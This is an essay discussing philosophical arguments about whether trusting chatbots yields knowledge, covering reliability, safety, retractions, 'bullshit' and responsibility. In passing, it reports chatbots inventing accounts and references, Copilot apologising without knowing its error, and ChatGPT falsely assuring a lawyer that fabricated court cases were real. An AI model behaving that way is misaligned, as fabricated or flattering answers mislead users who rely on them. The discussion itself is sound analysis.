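The problem is worse for chatbots because, as Magnus rightly says, their accuracy varies with the topic, the wording and the latest update. Throughout 2023, when he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label found in only a handful of papers, it replied that it had no information. If he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed subject, it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. So even earlier questions in a conversation can move an answer from one class to another.

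### Judging a chatbot as we judge people

Magnus uses the same example to argue against judging a source by testing it on things you already know. This test works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours does. But ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk and then invent an account of the thesis.

He thinks other familiar methods fail too. He argues that a chatbot can't have authority the way a reference book can, because it models only what people write, not the world they write about. A fluent style is no longer a sign of knowledge. Judging plausibility helps only to reject answers. For example, ChatGPT once named William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the thesis's proponents, which can't be right given the thesis's name. When a person sincerely tells you something plausible and little depends on it, that may be reason enough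 to believe it, but a chatbot gives no dependable sign of whether it is reporting or guessing. Asking several chatbots adds little, and anyone who also consults better sources hardly needs the chatbot.

This is convincing for readers who have only the answer, but less so for readers who know how well the system has answered similar questions. Magnus says he believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, although the website can't be sincere. Presumably he does so because such listings are usually right, and readers could have the same reason to rely on a chatbot for one kind of question.

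The experiments with Othello also cast doubt on his claim that chatbots lack a world model. He replies that the Othello network trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes discussions of Shakespeare's play. That may explain why a chatbot plays worse, but it doesn't show that its answers can't depend on the state of the board.

### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard grants that chatbots are mostly accurate and still denies that trusting them gives anyone knowledge. His argument has five steps:

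1. Relying on a source of information is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
2. Knowledge has a similar requirement, called safety: a belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false.
3. A source can be right nearly all the time without being safe.
4. Generative AI is such a source, because it easily produces false answers, and in surprising ways.
5. So a person whose only reason for believing something is that the AI said it doesn't know it, even if it is true.

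He supports the third step with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Nobody should trust it, and he notes that real parachutists carry a second chute. But the 1% failure rate explains this just as well. One death in 100 jumps is far too many, and a second chute that failed as often as the first, but independently of it, would cut the rate to one in 10,000.

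Suppose your lottery ticket has one chance in 14 million of winning, and after the draw you conclude from the odds alone that it lost. You are almost certainly right, but Pritchard says you don't know that it lost, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, whose staff take great care to print the right numbers. If he is right, no probability short of certainty is enough for knowledge by itself, and a true belief taken from a chatbot that was right 99.9% of the time might still not be knowledge.

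His fourth step is harder to accept for every answer. A leading model will almost always answer Paris when asked for the capital of France, however the user words the question, but it may be guessing when it gives the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. The words "formed as it was" bring back the generality problem, because whether the first belief is safe depends on how broadly we describe the method that formed it. Both beliefs could easily have been false if the method is "asking a chatbot", but the first seems safe if the method is "asking this chatbot about the capital of a large country".

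Pritchard could reply that a person who merely trusts the chatbot would have believed an invented answer just as readily, so the broad description fits her. That seems right for someone who believes whatever the chatbot says, but not for someone who uses it only for well-known facts.

### Do human experts pass?

Experts also make mistakes, but Pritchard says theirs are different because an honest expert is at least trying to be accurate, while a chatbot's inventions show what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". But a belief's safety depends on how easily it could have been false, whatever the reason. If a pharmacist and a chatbot are each wrong about one pair of medicines in fifty, and nothing distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones, a patient could just as easily get a false belief from either.

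An example that Pritchard borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey also counts against giving motives much weight. A creationist teaches evolution well because her job requires it, although she doesn't believe it. The curriculum keeps her lessons accurate. Pritchard thinks she betrays her pupils' trust, but he also says they can and should rely on what she tells them.

He could make a stronger reply, that good experts often notice the limits of what they know and say so, which makes the answers they do give safer to rely on. A chatbot that cites an invented reference in the same tone as a real one gives no such warning. But models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, and developers can train them to decline more often. Experts and chatbots therefore differ in degree, and researchers can measure the difference.

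### What a retraction shows

Pritchard also points out that chatbots usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user challenges it. Both a confused person and a liar would defend the claim, so he concludes that the chatbot was indifferent to truth all along.

To test this, we would need to know how often chatbots also retract true claims when challenged. Suppose a model retracts 90% of its false answers and 85% of its true ones. A retraction then multiplies the odds that the answer was false by only 90/85, or about 1.06. If the model retracted 90% of its false answers and 5% of its true ones, a retraction would multiply those odds by 18, and its retractions would be quite sensitive to the truth.

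Some cases suggest that a model's reply depends heavily on what the user says. In *Chatbot apologies* by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, a user opens a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had lost him $130. Copilot says it is really sorry and then asks what the topic was, so it apologised without any information about the answer. Magnus and colleagues explain such apologies as echoes of what people say in similar situations. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its court cases were real, it instead assured him that they were. A retraction is therefore poor evidence about how a model produced its first answer, and poor evidence that the answer was wrong.

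### Systems that search and test

In a footnote, Pritchard doubts that AI agents will deserve the trust we give people, because developers usually build them on generative AI. But he allows that developers might one day make AI a safe source, and he accepts that people can already gain knowledge from a chatbot by combining its output with independent support.

Some products now include checks on their outputs. A coding agent can run a program before handing it over, and Lean can check a proof. A newspaper reader can know the lottery result without knowing how the staff check the numbers, because their checks make her belief safe. By the same reasoning, a user who has never heard of Lean could know a theorem it has verified, provided that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

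Searching the web helps less, because a chatbot that finds a leaflet about two medicines may misreport it, and the leaflet itself may be wrong. How far Pritchard's argument applies to such a chatbot depends on whether anything would have caught a false answer before the user believed it.

### The charge of indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) put the point about indifference more bluntly by calling chatbot output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which need not involve that intention.

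Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbots are indifferent to truth, even when they are right, and so produce soft bullshit. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. Hicks and colleagues also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

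The first half of the argument proves little about reliability. A thermometer doesn't intend to tell the truth either, and we learn the temperature from it. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. The second half depends on what developers reward. It fits text prediction fairly well, but it fits much less well when developers rewarded a model for matching known solutions and penalised it for guessing. Calling every output bullshit also doesn't distinguish an invented reference from a sound calculation. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge asks for memorable names for particular faults instead of one moral judgement on everything. Such names would be more useful to a reader deciding what to check.

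### Someone to answer for it

Koskinen points out that nobody in a large research team can check all of its work, so each member has to trust colleagues to be honest and careful. She holds, with many philosophers of science, that only people who can take responsibility for what they do can be trusted in this way. Scientists can still rely on an instrument as long as somebody understands how it works and answers for it. But many learned systems reach their results in ways nobody can fully understand, so she argues that nobody can answer for those results as this trust requires.

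In her view, computational reliabilism doesn't solve this problem, because tests give scientists grounds for relying on a system but no responsible person to trust. She also considers whether a scientist and a system could together count as one responsible agent. Some philosophers allow this only if the scientist can monitor the system, which nobody can do fully here. Others drop that condition, but then the scientist has to answer for something they can't oversee.

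Answering for a tool may not require understanding it fully. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they could answer for the prescription by pointing to the drug's effects on patients. AlphaFold's developers can similarly answer for their tests and for what the system's confidence score covers.

Koskinen's case is stronger where a system's workings involve a choice of values. An image classifier for detecting tumours trades missed tumours against false alarms, and that trade-off may differ between groups of patients without anyone having decided that it should. A hospital that has measured the trade-off can take responsibility for it, which it could hardly do if nobody had noticed it.

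She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of such science, not that it produces no knowledge. Having someone responsible for a proof doesn't make it sounder, but a person whose reputation is at stake has a reason to look for errors and withdraw claims that fail, which can make later claims more reliable.

### Acting without knowing

People often act reasonably on things they don't know. The firm can pay your taxi fare because the app is right about 97% of the time and a mistake costs little. That decision is reasonable whether or not the accountant knows that the fare was £43.80.

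The same distinction weakens another of Pritchard's lottery examples. He says you would be appalled if a friend worked out from the odds that your ticket had lost and tore it up, because the friend didn't know it had lost. But tearing it up was a bad decision on the odds alone, since a ticket with one chance in 14 million of winning £5 million is worth about 36p on average, and destroying it gains nothing.

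The chatbot is wrong about pairs of medicines 2% of the time. If a mistake would do harm that you would pay £5,000 to avoid, the average loss from acting on its answer is £100. If taking the two tablets together tonight would relieve pain that you would pay £20 to avoid, the average gain is only £19.60, so it is better to wait for the pharmacist. Waiting is better even if the answer is true and a reliabilist would say that you know it. The same reasoning can be applied to the officers reading the radiation map, without a standard for knowledge that changes with the stakes.

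Whether you know a claim to be true matters more when you pass it on. If you tell a friend only that two medicines are safe together, she doesn't learn about the 2%, and she may take a larger dose or have a condition that makes the interaction worse. You could instead tell her where the answer came from and that nobody has checked it. Similarly, the student can build on the unchecked theorem if she states that she is assuming it, as mathematicians have long done with the Riemann hypothesis.
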